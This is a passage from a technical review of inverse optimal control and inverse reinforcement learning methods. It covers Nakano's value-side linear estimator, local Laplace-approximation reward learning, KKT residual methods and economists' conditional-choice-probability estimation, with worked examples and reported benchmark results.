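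Nakano scores a candidate cost by its *suboptimality gap*, which *Inverse Stochastic Control via Generalized Schrödinger Problems* (Nakano, 2026) had introduced for a wider class of problems. The gap is the expected cost of the observed motion under the candidate, minus the lowest expected cost that any control could achieve under that candidate. It can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when the observed motion is optimal for the candidate cost.

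The second term in this difference normally takes a lot of computation. On the cost side, where the features represent Φ, finding the lowest achievable cost means solving the forward problem for each candidate. In one of Nakano's examples, the cost is 10x² + θu² with θ unknown, and a formula gives the solution for every θ, but usually no such formula exists. The substitution exp(−v/σ²), the continuous counterpart of desirability, makes the HJB equation linear and the gap convex in the cost weights, but each evaluation still requires solving a partial differential equation, which is the same difficulty that slowed OptQ.

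On the *value side*, the features represent v:

v(t, x) = α₁ψ₁(t, x) + α₂ψ₂(t, x) + …

The HJB equation then gives a running cost for which v is optimal, and v at the final time gives the final cost. The lowest achievable cost is the average of v over the starting positions, so there is no forward problem to solve.

### One linear system

Substituting the derived cost into the gap shows how each part depends on the weights α. The time derivative and the Laplacian are linear in α, and so are the final cost and the average starting value. The term ½|∇v|² is quadratic. The observed agent's own effort is unknown, but it is the same for every candidate and drops out of the comparison. The result is

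gap(α) = ½αᵀBα + αᵀA + constant

with entries

B_jk = ∫ E[∇ψ_j · ∇ψ_k] dt

A_j = ∫ E[−∂ψ_j/∂t − (σ²/2)Δψ_j] dt + E[ψ_j at the end] − E[ψ_j at the start]

The objective is quadratic in the weights α, so its gradient is zero at the minimum and the best weights solve Bα = −A. This linear system has one unknown per feature and is solved only once, whereas OptV needs repeated Newton steps.

Every entry of A and B is an average over positions at a given time, so shuffling the labels of the tracked particles at every observation would leave both unchanged. Computing them doesn't require controls or velocities, and irregular observation times only change the weights in the time integral. But σ has to be obtained separately, for example from the size of the jumps between closely spaced observations.

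Nakano requires the gradients of the features to be linearly independent over the states in the data. A constant feature violates this condition because its gradient is zero, so any weight on it fits equally well. A pair such as x² and x² + 5 also violates it, as do two features that differ only in a region the agent never enters. In all these cases B has no inverse. If the gradients are nearly dependent, B has an inverse, but the inverse magnifies small errors in A.

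More simply, the gap equals half the squared distance between the fitted drift −∇v and the true drift ∇U, averaged over the visited positions and integrated over time. The method is therefore a least-squares fit to a drift that nobody measured directly. Nakano acknowledges that, before any choice of features, the criterion is the same as in *entropic action matching*, an existing method for learning dynamics from snapshots. The new parts are the single linear solve and the error analysis. A good fit isn't evidence that the agent is optimising anything, because any sufficiently well-behaved potential has a cost for which the motion is optimal. Nakano calls the control problem a representation of the data and doesn't claim that animals solve it.

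### A particle on a spring

The smallest useful example has one dimension and one feature, ψ = x²/2. A particle follows dX = −kX dt + σ dW, so it drifts towards zero at a rate k while noise perturbs it. Suppose the data come from the *stationary* regime, in which the distribution of positions no longer changes. The position then has mean zero and variance σ²/(2k).

The feature's first derivative is x and its second is 1. The start and end terms in A cancel because the distribution is the same at both times. Per unit of time, the linear system is

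α · E[x²] = σ²/2

Substituting the variance gives α = k. The value function is kx²/2, and its negative slope −kx is the observed drift. The HJB equation then gives the running cost

Φ(x) = k²x²/2 − σ²k/2

With k = 2 and σ = 1, the variance is 0.25, α is 2 and the running cost is 2x² − 1. The constant −1 offsets the average costs of position and effort, which are 0.5 each, so the total averages zero, as it must for the value function not to change with time.

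With α = 3, the running cost would be 4.5x² − 1.5, which averages −0.375 over the observed positions. Adding the observed effort of 0.5 gives 0.125 per unit of time. The best control for that cost would average zero, so the observed behaviour is 0.125 worse than optimal and α = 3 is wrong.

In this example, an error in the sample variance leads to a larger error in the cost. If the sample variance is 0.20 instead of 0.25, α is 2.5, which is 25% too high, and the coefficient of x² in the cost is 3.125 instead of 2, which is 56% too high. Doubling the assumed σ² doubles the value function and quadruples the cost, but doesn't change the shape of either.

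### Simulated particles and real buffalo

Nakano's first test used a particle with two resting places, at −1 and 1, separated by a barrier of height 0.25 in the potential. The estimator had 21 Gaussian features. For comparison, Nakano fitted the drift with the Euler–Maruyama method, which treats the drift as constant between observations, and also estimated the potential from the logarithm of the density of positions. In a stationary system, the potential is σ²/2 times that logarithm, plus a constant. The errors in the potential with 10,000 simulated paths were:

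| Time between observations | Linear system | Euler–Maruyama | Log-density, standard smoothing | Log-density, best smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0058 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0322 | 0.0054 | 0.0014 |

Sparse observations barely affect the linear system, while Euler–Maruyama has an error that more data can't remove. The log-density method (last column) does nearly as well as the linear system, but its smoothing was tuned against the true answer, which a real user wouldn't have. The linear system's bigger advantage is that it also handles potentials that change over time, where the log-density formula generally fails. In a test with a barrier that rose and fell, the linear system's relative error was 3.6% at the two shorter intervals and 4.3% at the longest.

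Adding features did little harm. With 1,000 paths, the error fell from 0.0178 with 5 features to 0.0016 with 13, and stayed near 0.0015 with 81. With 81 features, the gradients were so close to linearly dependent that B was numerically singular, and Nakano had to add a tiny constant to its diagonal to keep the solution stable.

All these errors are in the potential. The running cost is harder to estimate because it depends on derivatives. In the two-well test, where σ was 0.4, a ripple in v only 0.001 high, with a wavelength of 0.5, would change the running cost by about 0.013 through the Laplacian alone.

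In two dimensions, with four resting places, 2,000 paths and 169 features, the error was 0.0031. Nakano then added a rotating drift that left the long-run distribution of positions unchanged. Even when rotation made up 85% of the drift's energy, the error stayed between 0.0048 and 0.0069. So this kind of rotation doesn't corrupt the estimate, but it is also missing from it. For example, an animal that constantly circles a waterhole and one that wanders around it at random could have the same fitted value function.

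The real data were 1,725 GPS positions recorded over 250 days from Pepper, an African buffalo in Kruger National Park. The gaps between positions ranged from three minutes to 5.1 days. The linear system used every position, whereas the Euler–Maruyama fit had to drop steps longer than six hours. There is no true potential to compare with, so Nakano used the log-density estimate as a reference. The linear system's estimate had a correlation of 0.37 with this reference and a rank correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.34 and 0.40 for Euler–Maruyama. For a second buffalo, Cilla, the figures were 0.67 and 0.73 for the linear system and 0.42 and 0.48 for Euler–Maruyama.

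This is weak evidence, because the linear system and the log-density method would give the same answer in a stationary system with unlimited data and enough features. A correlation of 0.37 therefore suggests that at least one of them is far from that answer. Nakano also estimated that about half of each buffalo's fitted drift energy was rotational, a component the model leaves out. The paper presents the buffalo study as an illustration of the workflow rather than an ecological validation.

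### Learning a value function that leads to the goal

A fitted value function may have a dip in a region the data doesn't cover, and a robot following the function's slope would then stop there instead of at the goal. *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by requiring the learned function to be a control-Lyapunov function. This design method is old, but here the expert's movements determine the function's shape.

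The system has known dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, with noise added to the expert's control. The learned policy follows the negative slope of the fitted function V, adjusted for how the control enters the system and multiplied by a positive factor λ(x), which scales the control differently in different states. V is a polynomial, and for a fixed λ the predicted next position is linear in its coefficients, so fitting them to the recorded movements is again a least-squares problem.

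The stability conditions are inequalities that must hold at every point in space, including points without data. Tesfazgi and colleagues replace them with the stricter requirement that certain polynomials be sums of squares, which a convex solver can check. Because fitting V and λ together would not be a convex problem, they first fit V so that its slope vanishes only at the goal, and then fit λ so that it is large enough for V to fall along every path.

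They prove that with one particular formula for λ, the policy is optimal for a cost that is positive away from the target. But the algorithm fits λ by requiring only stability, which doesn't guarantee such a cost. Suppose a system moves away from its target when uncontrolled, with dx/dt = x + u, and the learned control is u = −1.5x. The system then returns to the target at rate 0.5. With an effort cost of ½u², the matching value function is 0.75x², and the HJB equation gives a state cost of −0.375x², which rewards the agent for being far from the target.

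In a first test, Tesfazgi and colleagues chose a value function and derived dynamics to match it. With 49 sample movements from one quarter of the space, the contours of the learned value function matched the true ones only in that quarter, although the policy still reached the goal from everywhere. With samples from the whole space, the contours matched throughout, apart from small deviations.

The second test used 30 handwritten shapes, each drawn seven times. The researchers added unstable dynamics of their own, so that the pen would drift away without control. They compared their method with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains neural networks for the reward and the policy, and with CLF-DM, which plans a stable movement but leaves the control to a separate system. Lower is better on all three measures:

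| Average over all shapes | Tesfazgi and colleagues | AIRL | CLF-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (× 1,000) | 67 | 8 | 13 |
| Dynamic time warping | 124 | 333 | 70 |
| Piecewise curve mapping | 85.5 | 334.3 | 54.5 |

The last two measures compare the geometry of the curves, and on these the method of Tesfazgi and colleagues clearly beat AIRL, but its mean squared error was about eight times worse. AIRL sometimes settled at the wrong point or became unstable, which their method rules out by construction. However, their method received the exact dynamics, while AIRL had to learn from samples. The test supports the claim about stability better than the broader claim that the method captures the writer's preferences, since nobody knows a writer's true cost function.

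### What the formulas assume

All these methods rely on a quadratic control cost. This makes the best control proportional to the slope of v, which gives an explicit formula for the minimum in the HJB equation. With a different known control cost, we could still compute the minimum at each point, but the gap would generally no longer be quadratic in the weights. If the control cost is unknown, v alone doesn't determine the running cost.

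Dvijotham and Todorov's continuous models also require noise and control to act through the same channels, and they must penalise control less where the noise is larger. This isn't always possible, because technological constraints may determine where the control acts, as *Stochastic control liaisons* (2020) notes. If noise and control enter through different channels, we can still differentiate a known v to get the cost, but the exponential substitution generally no longer makes the HJB equation linear.

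Nakano's model is narrower still, because the control moves every coordinate of the position directly. A motor applies a force, which changes velocity first and position only later, so the model doesn't fit a robot arm with momentum. The model also has no passive drift, so a current that carries a swimmer downstream would count as the swimmer's own choice. We can interpret the whole drift as the agent's optimal control only if it is the gradient of a potential. For any other drift, the estimator returns only the closest gradient.

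## Keeping reward features with local approximations or cheaper solves

Levine and Koltun keep reward features but avoid solving the forward problem, because their algorithm compares the expert's path only with slightly different paths rather than every path the expert might have taken.

### Comparing a path with its neighbours

The algorithm applies to tasks with continuous states and actions, deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps. Once we know the starting state, the sequence of actions u determines the whole path, so we can write the total reward as a function r(u) of the actions alone. The maximum-entropy model then gives

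P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ

The integral runs over every possible action sequence ũ, and computing it exactly requires a forward solve. Levine and Koltun replace the total reward with its second-order expansion around the demonstrated actions:

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

The gradient g contains the change in total reward from a small nudge to each action. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the total reward curves. If it curves downwards in every direction, the exponential of this expansion is a Gaussian bump, and the integral has a formula. (Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation.) The top of the bump is at u − H⁻¹g, and the total reward there is r(u) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g. Putting the formula for the integral into P(u) cancels r(u) and leaves

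log P(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of actions in the sequence, counting each motor at each step separately.

The first term is minus the reward that the expert would gain by moving to the top of the nearby peak. It is at most zero, and reaches zero when the gradient is zero. The second term is large when the peak is steep, so that small departures from the path lose a lot of reward. Rewards that place the demonstration near the top of a steep peak therefore get a high likelihood. The second term also rules out the trivial answer of a reward that is zero everywhere. Such a reward has no gradient, which maximizes the first term, but its curvature is also zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

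We can check the formula on a single action with r(u) = −½θ(u − m)², where the expert aims for m and θ is unknown. The gradient is −θ(u − m) and the Hessian is −θ, so

log P(u) = −½θ(u − m)² + ½ log θ − ½ log 2π

This is exactly the log-density of a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1/θ. The approximation has no error here because the reward is already quadratic. Over several demonstrations, the best θ is one divided by the mean squared deviation from m. An expert with a root-mean-square deviation of 2 gets a θ of 0.25, and one with a deviation of 1 gets a θ of 1. If every demonstration hits m exactly, the estimate of θ is infinite.

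With two features, the gradient determines the ratio of the weights, and the curvature determines their overall scale. Suppose a driver chooses the gap u, in metres, to the car in front. One feature, −½u², favours no gap, and the other, −½(u − 10)², favours a gap of 10 metres. With weights θ₁ and θ₂, the best gap is 10θ₂/(θ₁ + θ₂), and the curvature is −(θ₁ + θ₂). If the recorded gaps average 7 metres with a variance of 4, the average implies that θ₂ is 70% of the total weight, and the variance implies that the total is 1/4. The weights are therefore θ₁ = 0.075 and θ₂ = 0.175.

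### One pass along the path

The Hessian has a row and a column for every action at every step. A four-link arm with one motor per link and 100 steps has 400 torques, and solving a linear system of that size takes very roughly 400³ = 64 million operations. That is far fewer than the 25 billion or more grid cells that value iteration would need for the same arm. But the computation grows with the cube of the path length, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight.

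Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear growth by linearising the dynamics around the demonstration, which drops the second derivatives of the next state with respect to the actions. The remaining matrices have a regular structure because each reward depends on only one step and an action can't affect earlier states. A torque at step 3 changes the states from step 3 onwards, so the gradient g has to include its effect on the rewards at all those steps. To avoid adding these effects separately for every torque, the algorithm works backwards from the last step with a single vector, the derivative of the remaining reward with respect to the current state. At each step it multiplies this vector by the derivative of the dynamics and adds the local reward gradient. A similar pair of passes solves for H⁻¹g and gives the determinant.

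If the expert's path is locally optimal, the vector in the backward pass is the gradient of a value function for nearby paths. The algorithm computes this gradient from the reward, and only at the states the expert visited, so no one has to choose value features.

Levine and Koltun found that the version without linearisation gave similar results in their tests, and they consider it practical for paths of moderate length.

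### Weighted sums and more flexible rewards

In the linear variant, the reward is a weighted sum of given features, so g and H are both linear in the weights. The approximate log-likelihood is concave wherever the total reward curves downwards in every direction, so a search within that region can't get stuck at an inferior solution. But arbitrary initial weights may lie outside the region and place a demonstration in a valley of the reward, where the likelihood formula breaks down. To start inside it, Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature with zero gradient and constant downward curvature, and double its weight until every demonstration lies on a peak. They then gradually reduce this weight to zero, because dropping it too quickly makes the computation unstable.

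The second variant allows the reward to be a nonlinear function of the features. It uses a *Gaussian process*, which fits a flexible function that gives similar rewards to points with similar feature values. The algorithm learns the reward at the feature values that occur in the demonstrations and how strongly each feature affects similarity, then interpolates the reward at other feature values. This variant works with less informative features but needs more demonstrations.

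Both variants use derivatives of the features, so they are poorly suited to features that jump from one value to another. For the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, for example, whether a turn is a hard left is a natural feature, but it has no useful derivative. The choice of street is also discrete, so it can't be varied slightly.

### Experts who are only locally optimal

The expansion contains no information about distant paths, which Levine and Koltun regard as an advantage as well as a limitation. Their example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. No small change to the steering would improve the drive, although a different route would.

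Suppose the total reward has two equally sharp peaks, one for each route, and the expert's peak is lower by 5. Under the exact maximum-entropy model, the expert would take that route only about 0.7% of the time. A learner using the exact model would therefore raise the route's reward, perhaps by assigning a positive reward to traffic lights. The local likelihood at the top of a peak depends only on its curvature, which is the same for both routes, so the lower peak does not lead the local learner to make this change.

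The same property loses information when the expert did choose the route carefully. The commuter who prefers the ring road to a shorter route with more turns shows how much they dislike turns, but the local method learns nothing from this choice because the two routes are far apart. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that methods that assume global optimality can learn more from each demonstration when the assumption is true.

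### Tests against OptV and maximum-entropy learning

Levine and Koltun compared both variants with OptV and with grid-based maximum-entropy learning. The first task was navigation on a plane, where the true reward had a peak in the centre, four pits around it and a penalty on the squared size of each step. The methods learned from 4 to 64 example paths. Levine and Koltun scored each learned reward by computing its best paths from 32 new starting points and measuring how much less true reward these paths earned than the best paths under the true reward.

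Both local variants converged to the correct policy, and the linear one needed fewer examples. This held whether the examples were globally or only locally optimal. Maximum-entropy learning did not converge to the correct policy from locally optimal examples, however many it received, and its grid caused further errors. OptV had trouble in parts of the plane that the examples didn't cover.

The second task was the simulated robot arm, with a reward that depended on the position of its tip. On a two-link arm, OptV could not generalise meaningfully. Levine and Koltun then increased the number of links from 2 to 8, which raised the state from 4 to 16 dimensions. OptV's running time grew exponentially, while the local variants' running time grew moderately and the quality of their rewards hardly declined.

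The comparison gave both the reward learners and OptV an advantage. All the reward learners received 25 evenly spaced Gaussians and the squared size of the action as features. The Gaussians could represent the state-dependent part of the true reward, so the linear variant only had to find 26 weights in a model that was already correct. OptV adapted its value features to the data using Dvijotham and Todorov's own procedure, but nothing guaranteed that these features could represent the true value function. OptV's advantage was that Levine and Koltun gave it the true weight for the action penalty, because it can't learn that term. The other methods had to learn this weight.

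The examples may also have put OptV at a disadvantage. They came from an optimiser, so they lacked the human mistakes that OptV uses to learn about bad states. OptV's running time was exponential because it used a grid of torques. With 10 levels per motor, a two-link arm has 100 combinations and an eight-link arm has 100 million. Sampling the torques at random would avoid the grid but add some noise, so the timing result reflects this implementation more than the approach of learning values first.

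The result on generalisation is harder to dismiss. A reward feature placed over a pit has the same meaning whether the path passes on the left or the right, and a few examples are enough to estimate its weight. But the experiment tested only one side of the dispute over which features are easier to design, because no task gave OptV good value features and the other methods poor reward features. The closest was a version of the two-link test that used only the coordinates of the arm's tip as features, from which only the Gaussian-process variant learned the reward. That is good evidence for modelling rewards nonlinearly, but no learning method could represent a peak with four pits as a weighted sum of two coordinates.

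Finally, people drove a simulated car in three styles, and the nonlinear variant learned from sixteen 13-second examples. The features were speed, distance from the lane centre, and Gaussians around the other cars. Since nobody knows a human driver's true reward, Levine and Koltun compared the paths that were best under the learned rewards with human drives they had held back:

| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind others (s) | Time close in front (s) |
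|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

"Close" means within two car lengths. The styles are clearly recognisable, and the speeds of the first two match almost exactly. The learned tailgater is 15% slower than the human one and never gets in front of another car. The grid methods could not have been used for this task, because the simulator had continuous steering, speed and rotation.

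### Finding a starting path in a new situation

A reward learned from local comparisons still has to produce behaviour in new situations, and for a high-dimensional robot the planner will usually be local too. Byravan, Montfort and colleagues describe a problem with this in *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration*. A local planner improves an initial path it is given, and the learned cost explains the demonstration only relative to nearby paths. If an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, it is unclear which side the initial path should take, and the best path on the wrong side may look nothing like what a person would do. Levine and Koltun avoided this problem in their tests by computing the evaluation paths with a global solver and then refining them.

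Byravan and colleagues split the task in two. They scatter 210,000 arm configurations around the straight line from start to goal, link each to its 15 nearest neighbours, and run ordinary maximum-entropy learning on the resulting graph. This brings back the inner loop, but on a tractable graph. A second model, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, then turns the chosen route into a smooth movement.

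The test used a seven-joint arm and demonstrations from four people. On scenes held back from training, the arm succeeded in 90% of attempts to approach an object from the right and 88% from the left. It carried a full can without spilling in only 66% of attempts, probably because the graph was too sparse to represent small tilts. The number of configurations needed for a given density still grows exponentially with the number of joints, so this remedy loses some of the benefit of the local approximation.

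### Measuring violations of the optimality conditions

The gradient is zero at any smooth local optimum, so one could also drop the curvature term and look for weights that make the gradient small. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, developed this idea for convex optimisation problems in general, including consumer choice and electricity networks. In robotics the approach is called *inverse KKT*, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy.

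These conditions extend "the slope is zero" to problems with constraints. Each constraint gets a *multiplier*, a number that measures how much the best achievable cost would change if the constraint shifted slightly. In a control problem, the dynamics are constraints, because the next state must be the one the current state and action produce. The multiplier on the next state measures how the future cost would change if that state were slightly different, which is the slope of the value function at that state.

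For example, suppose a cart at position x moves to x + u, with an effort cost of ½u² and an unknown position cost of ½θx². We observe it at 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the controls are −4, −2 and −1. Write λ for the multiplier at the current position and λ′ for the one at the next. The optimality conditions are

u + λ′ = 0 and λ = θx + λ′

The first condition, which balances effort against future cost, gives multipliers of 4, 2 and 1 at positions 4, 2 and 1. The multipliers equal the positions because the value function here is ½x², whose slope is x. The second condition is 4 = 4θ + 2 at position 4 and 2 = 2θ + 1 at position 2, and both give θ = 0.5.

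The second condition is the differentiated Bellman equation, which we solved by subtraction, as in value-first learning. Here, however, we described the value function only at the visited states, where its unknown slopes are free numbers, one for each state. The method therefore requires cost features but no value-function basis.

With noisy data, the conditions won't all hold exactly. Keshavarz and colleagues therefore define *residuals*, the amounts by which the conditions are violated, and choose the weights and multipliers that minimise a penalty on them. The residuals are linear in both, so the problem is convex. Large residuals at the solution indicate that the assumed model is wrong. As with the HJB fits to recorded controls, a normalisation has to exclude the all-zero solution. In the cart example, the fixed ½ in front of u² does this.

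The same framework can fit a value function when the cost is known. In a control example, Keshavarz and colleagues observed 100 steps of a controller that plans ahead at every step, and fitted a quadratic value function to explain its actions. A much simpler controller using this function had an average cost of 173.4 over 1,000 steps, compared with 173.0 for the original.

Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, applied the idea to unknown cost weights. Fitting the weights and the multipliers together comes down to one matrix differential equation and one least-squares problem. They compared it with three methods that have an inner loop: Abbeel and Ng's, the maximum-margin planning of Ratliff and colleagues, and a method by Mombaur and colleagues that searches for the cost whose best path is closest to the observed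 one. The table gives the average computing time in seconds over 50 trials, with the number of forward problems in brackets:

| System | Mombaur | Abbeel and Ng | Ratliff | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, quadratic cost | 280 (129) | 68 (28) | 117 (48) | 4 (0) |
| Unicycle | 448 (133) | 63 (20) | 280 (100) | 2 (0) |
| Elastic rod | 95 (71) | 9 (5) | 15 (10) | 1 (0) |

The residual method was also the most accurate. Its error in the weights was below 0.0001 on every system, while the best of the other methods had errors between 0.03 and 0.07. However, all the methods received perfect recordings of optimal behaviour. When Johnson and colleagues gave the true cost a large extra term that the features couldn't represent, the residual method did about as well as the others.

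Measurement errors are a more serious problem. If we record the cart's third position as 2.2 instead of 2 and calculate the controls from the recorded positions, the estimate of θ becomes 0.55 at one step and 0.27 at the next. Bayen and Thai (2018), in *Imputing a variational inequality function or a convex objective function*, show that the earlier residual methods are not robust to such errors and need complete observations. Bayen and Thai instead propose minimising a weighted sum of the residual and a distance term.

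Residuals can also mislead when the recording is perfect but the expert is inconsistent. For the driver whose gaps average 7 metres with a variance of 4, fixing θ₁ at 1 as the normalisation and minimising the average squared gradient gives θ₂ = 17/13, or about 1.31, which implies a preferred gap of 5.7 metres. More data would not correct this, because a smaller θ₂ makes the reward flatter, which shrinks the gradient at every gap the driver tried. Levine and Koltun's curvature term offsets this, and their formula gives 7 metres on the same data. The curvature also distinguishes a peak from a valley. In the convex problems of Keshavarz and colleagues, only optimal solutions satisfy the conditions, but in a nonlinear control problem the worst path can satisfy them too.

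The choice of optimality condition also matters when an exact model can't fit the data. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in their survey *Inverse Optimization*, explain that several ways of writing the optimality conditions are equivalent when the observed decision must be exactly optimal. When we only penalise violations, each can lead to a different loss function and so a different estimate.

### Approximating each forward solve

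Other methods keep the inner loop and reduce the work inside it. This preserves the comparison with distant paths that local methods give up.

In *Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control and Its Application for Mental Simulation*, Huang, Farahmand and colleagues replace the table of values with a regression. Working backwards from the final step, they compute target values at a sample of states and fit a smooth function to those values. They then simulate a few hundred paths from the resulting policy to estimate the expected feature counts. A theorem bounds the loss from these shortcuts in terms of the regression error, the number of simulated paths and the number of demonstrations. The regression error is the main weakness, because it generally shrinks more slowly as the number of dimensions rises.

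Huang and colleagues used the method to predict how one person in a video reacts to another, for example in a handshake or a punch, with 819 numbers describing each pose. An earlier approach had grouped the poses into 100 clusters and solved the forward problem on those. The new method assigned a higher probability to the real reactions for all six types of interaction. Its best prediction was also closer to the real reaction for four of them, while the earlier approach did better for hugging and pushing. With a simpler 45-number description of the joints, the two methods' best predictions were about equally good, so the regression seems most useful when the state is too complex to divide into clusters.

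### Restarting the learner where the expert has been

When the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to solve the forward problem by trial and error, and it spends much of its effort finding where the reward is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) reduces this exploration by starting the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations, much as knowing a few points along the shortest route through a maze makes it faster to solve.

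They prove that the saving can be exponential. Their example is a tree in which every state has the same number of actions and each action leads to a new branch. The expert always goes left, and each candidate reward is 1 at a single endpoint and 0 everywhere else. A learner that starts at the root can't tell which endpoint has the reward until it reaches that endpoint. With 2 actions and 20 steps, there are over a million endpoints, and a standard algorithm has to search them again for each candidate reward. In general, the number of interactions can grow as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps.

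If the learner starts at the expert's last decision, it has only two actions to try. Once it has a policy for that step, it can start one step earlier, try both actions there, and then follow the policy it already has. Swamy and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that works backwards through the episode, and prove that the number of interactions grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

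The drawback is that the learner doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the learner makes an error only at the first step, 10% of the time, after which it loses one point at every step. Training samples all the steps equally, so the average training error is 0.001, but the expected loss in a real episode is about 10 points. In the worst case, the loss is the training error times the square of the number of steps, whereas for standard algorithms it is proportional to the number of steps.

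Their practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore mixes the two, starting some episodes from an expert state and the others in the usual way. Swamy and colleagues tested it on simulated walking robots and on two mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, with 25 demonstrations each. The baseline was a strengthened version of generative adversarial imitation learning, a standard neural method with an inner loop. On four of the five tasks, FILTER found good policies with significantly fewer interactions than the baseline. An equal mix worked best for walking, but in the mazes, where exploration is hardest, it was better to start every episode from an expert state.

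These results support the argument about exploration, although the measured gains are much smaller than the theorem's exponential gap, which is a worst case. The tests scored the learned policies, not the learned rewards. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, since an experiment with a real car can't begin in the middle of a skid.

### Updating the reward before the solve has finished

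A small change in the reward usually changes the values only a little, so solving each forward problem from scratch wastes most of the previous solution. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, starting from values with a hundredth of the usual error cuts value iteration from nearly 700 sweeps to about 230. *Single-loop* methods go further and update the soft Q-function only once for each reward update.

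This approach uses the same likelihood and gradient as maximum-entropy learning. In each round, the algorithm slightly improves the current Q-function, simulates a path from its softmax policy and takes one gradient step on the reward weights. The policy is never quite optimal for the current reward, so the gradient is slightly wrong. The step sizes must let the policy keep up with changes in the reward.

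Siliang Zeng and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2022, but their convergence proof assumed an accurate soft Q-function, which the practical version didn't have. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) removed this assumption and extended the proof to neural network rewards. It shows that the algorithm gets within ε of the best achievable solution after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁸.

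The proof requires very wide two-layer networks. Such a network behaves almost like a weighted sum of fixed random features, so the objective is nearly concave in the reward's parameters, as it would be with an ordinary reward basis. The proof also assumes a finite number of actions and a strong regularity condition on the Q-function updates.

This rate is slow, since halving the error can take 256 times as many steps. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that keeps a short inner loop and adds one Q-update to it each round. It needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds, but because the loop grows, the total number of Q-updates is again proportional to 1/ε⁸. So these bounds show that the inner loop is unnecessary for convergence, but not that removing it saves any computation.

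In experiments with one demonstration for each of four simulated robots, the single-loop method reached between 83% and 99.5% of the expert's score, and it scored highest of the tested methods on three of them. However, unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the implementation uses continuous actions and trains the policy for ten episodes between reward updates, starting from the previous round's networks. The scores therefore support reusing the previous solution and stopping each solve early, but they don't test the extreme case of a single Q-update per reward step.

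## Turning reward features into value features through the expert's policy

A designer who has good reward features can use the expert's behaviour to turn them into value features instead of inventing value features separately. If a reward feature is the length of a road segment, the matching value feature is the distance the expert is expected to drive from the current location to the destination. Unlike straight-line distance, this includes any detour the expert takes to reach the only bridge over a river. Economists worked out this conversion in the early 1990s to avoid repeatedly solving the control problem when estimating their own models.

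### The economists' loop

In 1987, John Rust estimated how a maintenance manager, Harold Zurcher, decided when to replace bus engines. An old engine costs more to run, replacing it has a large one-off cost, and the record showed only the decisions. Rust's *nested fixed point* algorithm searches for the cost parameters that make the recorded decisions most probable, running soft value iteration to convergence for each candidate. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021), Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, this is the same method as maximum causal entropy learning, the version of maximum-entropy learning based on the soft Bellman equation. Both have the same policy and gradient.

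A one-room example shows the work involved. Every minute, a person in the room chooses to stay or leave. Leaving ends the episode with a reward of 0, and staying brings an unknown reward θ and leads back to the same choice. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert stays 80% of the time. (The reward for leaving has to be assigned, because behaviour alone can't determine both rewards.)

The nested fixed point algorithm might start with θ = 0 and solve V = ln(1 + exp(0.9V)). Starting from V = 0, it takes about 25 sweeps to get within 0.001 of the solution, V = 1.80. An agent with that value would stay 83.5% of the time, which is slightly too often. The algorithm therefore lowers θ and solves the equation again.

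One alternative, which Kang attributes to Su and Judd (2012), solves for the values and the reward parameters together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint. This removes the nesting, but the optimiser then has to solve for a value at every state.

### Reading values from choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided repeatedly solving the control problem by estimating the expert's policy before estimating any reward. Economists call a policy *conditional choice probabilities*. The simplest estimate is how often the expert took each action in the same state or, as Hotz and Miller allow, in similar states.

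Under the maximum-entropy model, V(s) = Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) for every action a. In the room, leaving has a Q of 0, so

V = 0 − ln 0.2 = 1.609

The same formula applied to staying gives Q(stay) = 1.609 + ln 0.8 = 1.386. This Q also equals θ + 0.9V, so

θ = 1.386 − 0.9 × 1.609 = −0.062

The expert mildly dislikes staying, even though it stays 80% of the time. In the economists' version of the model, the agent's tastes vary randomly from minute to minute, and staying preserves the chance to act on them later. An agent that got no reward from staying would still stay 83.5% of the time, so the expert's lower rate indicates that its reward for staying is slightly negative.

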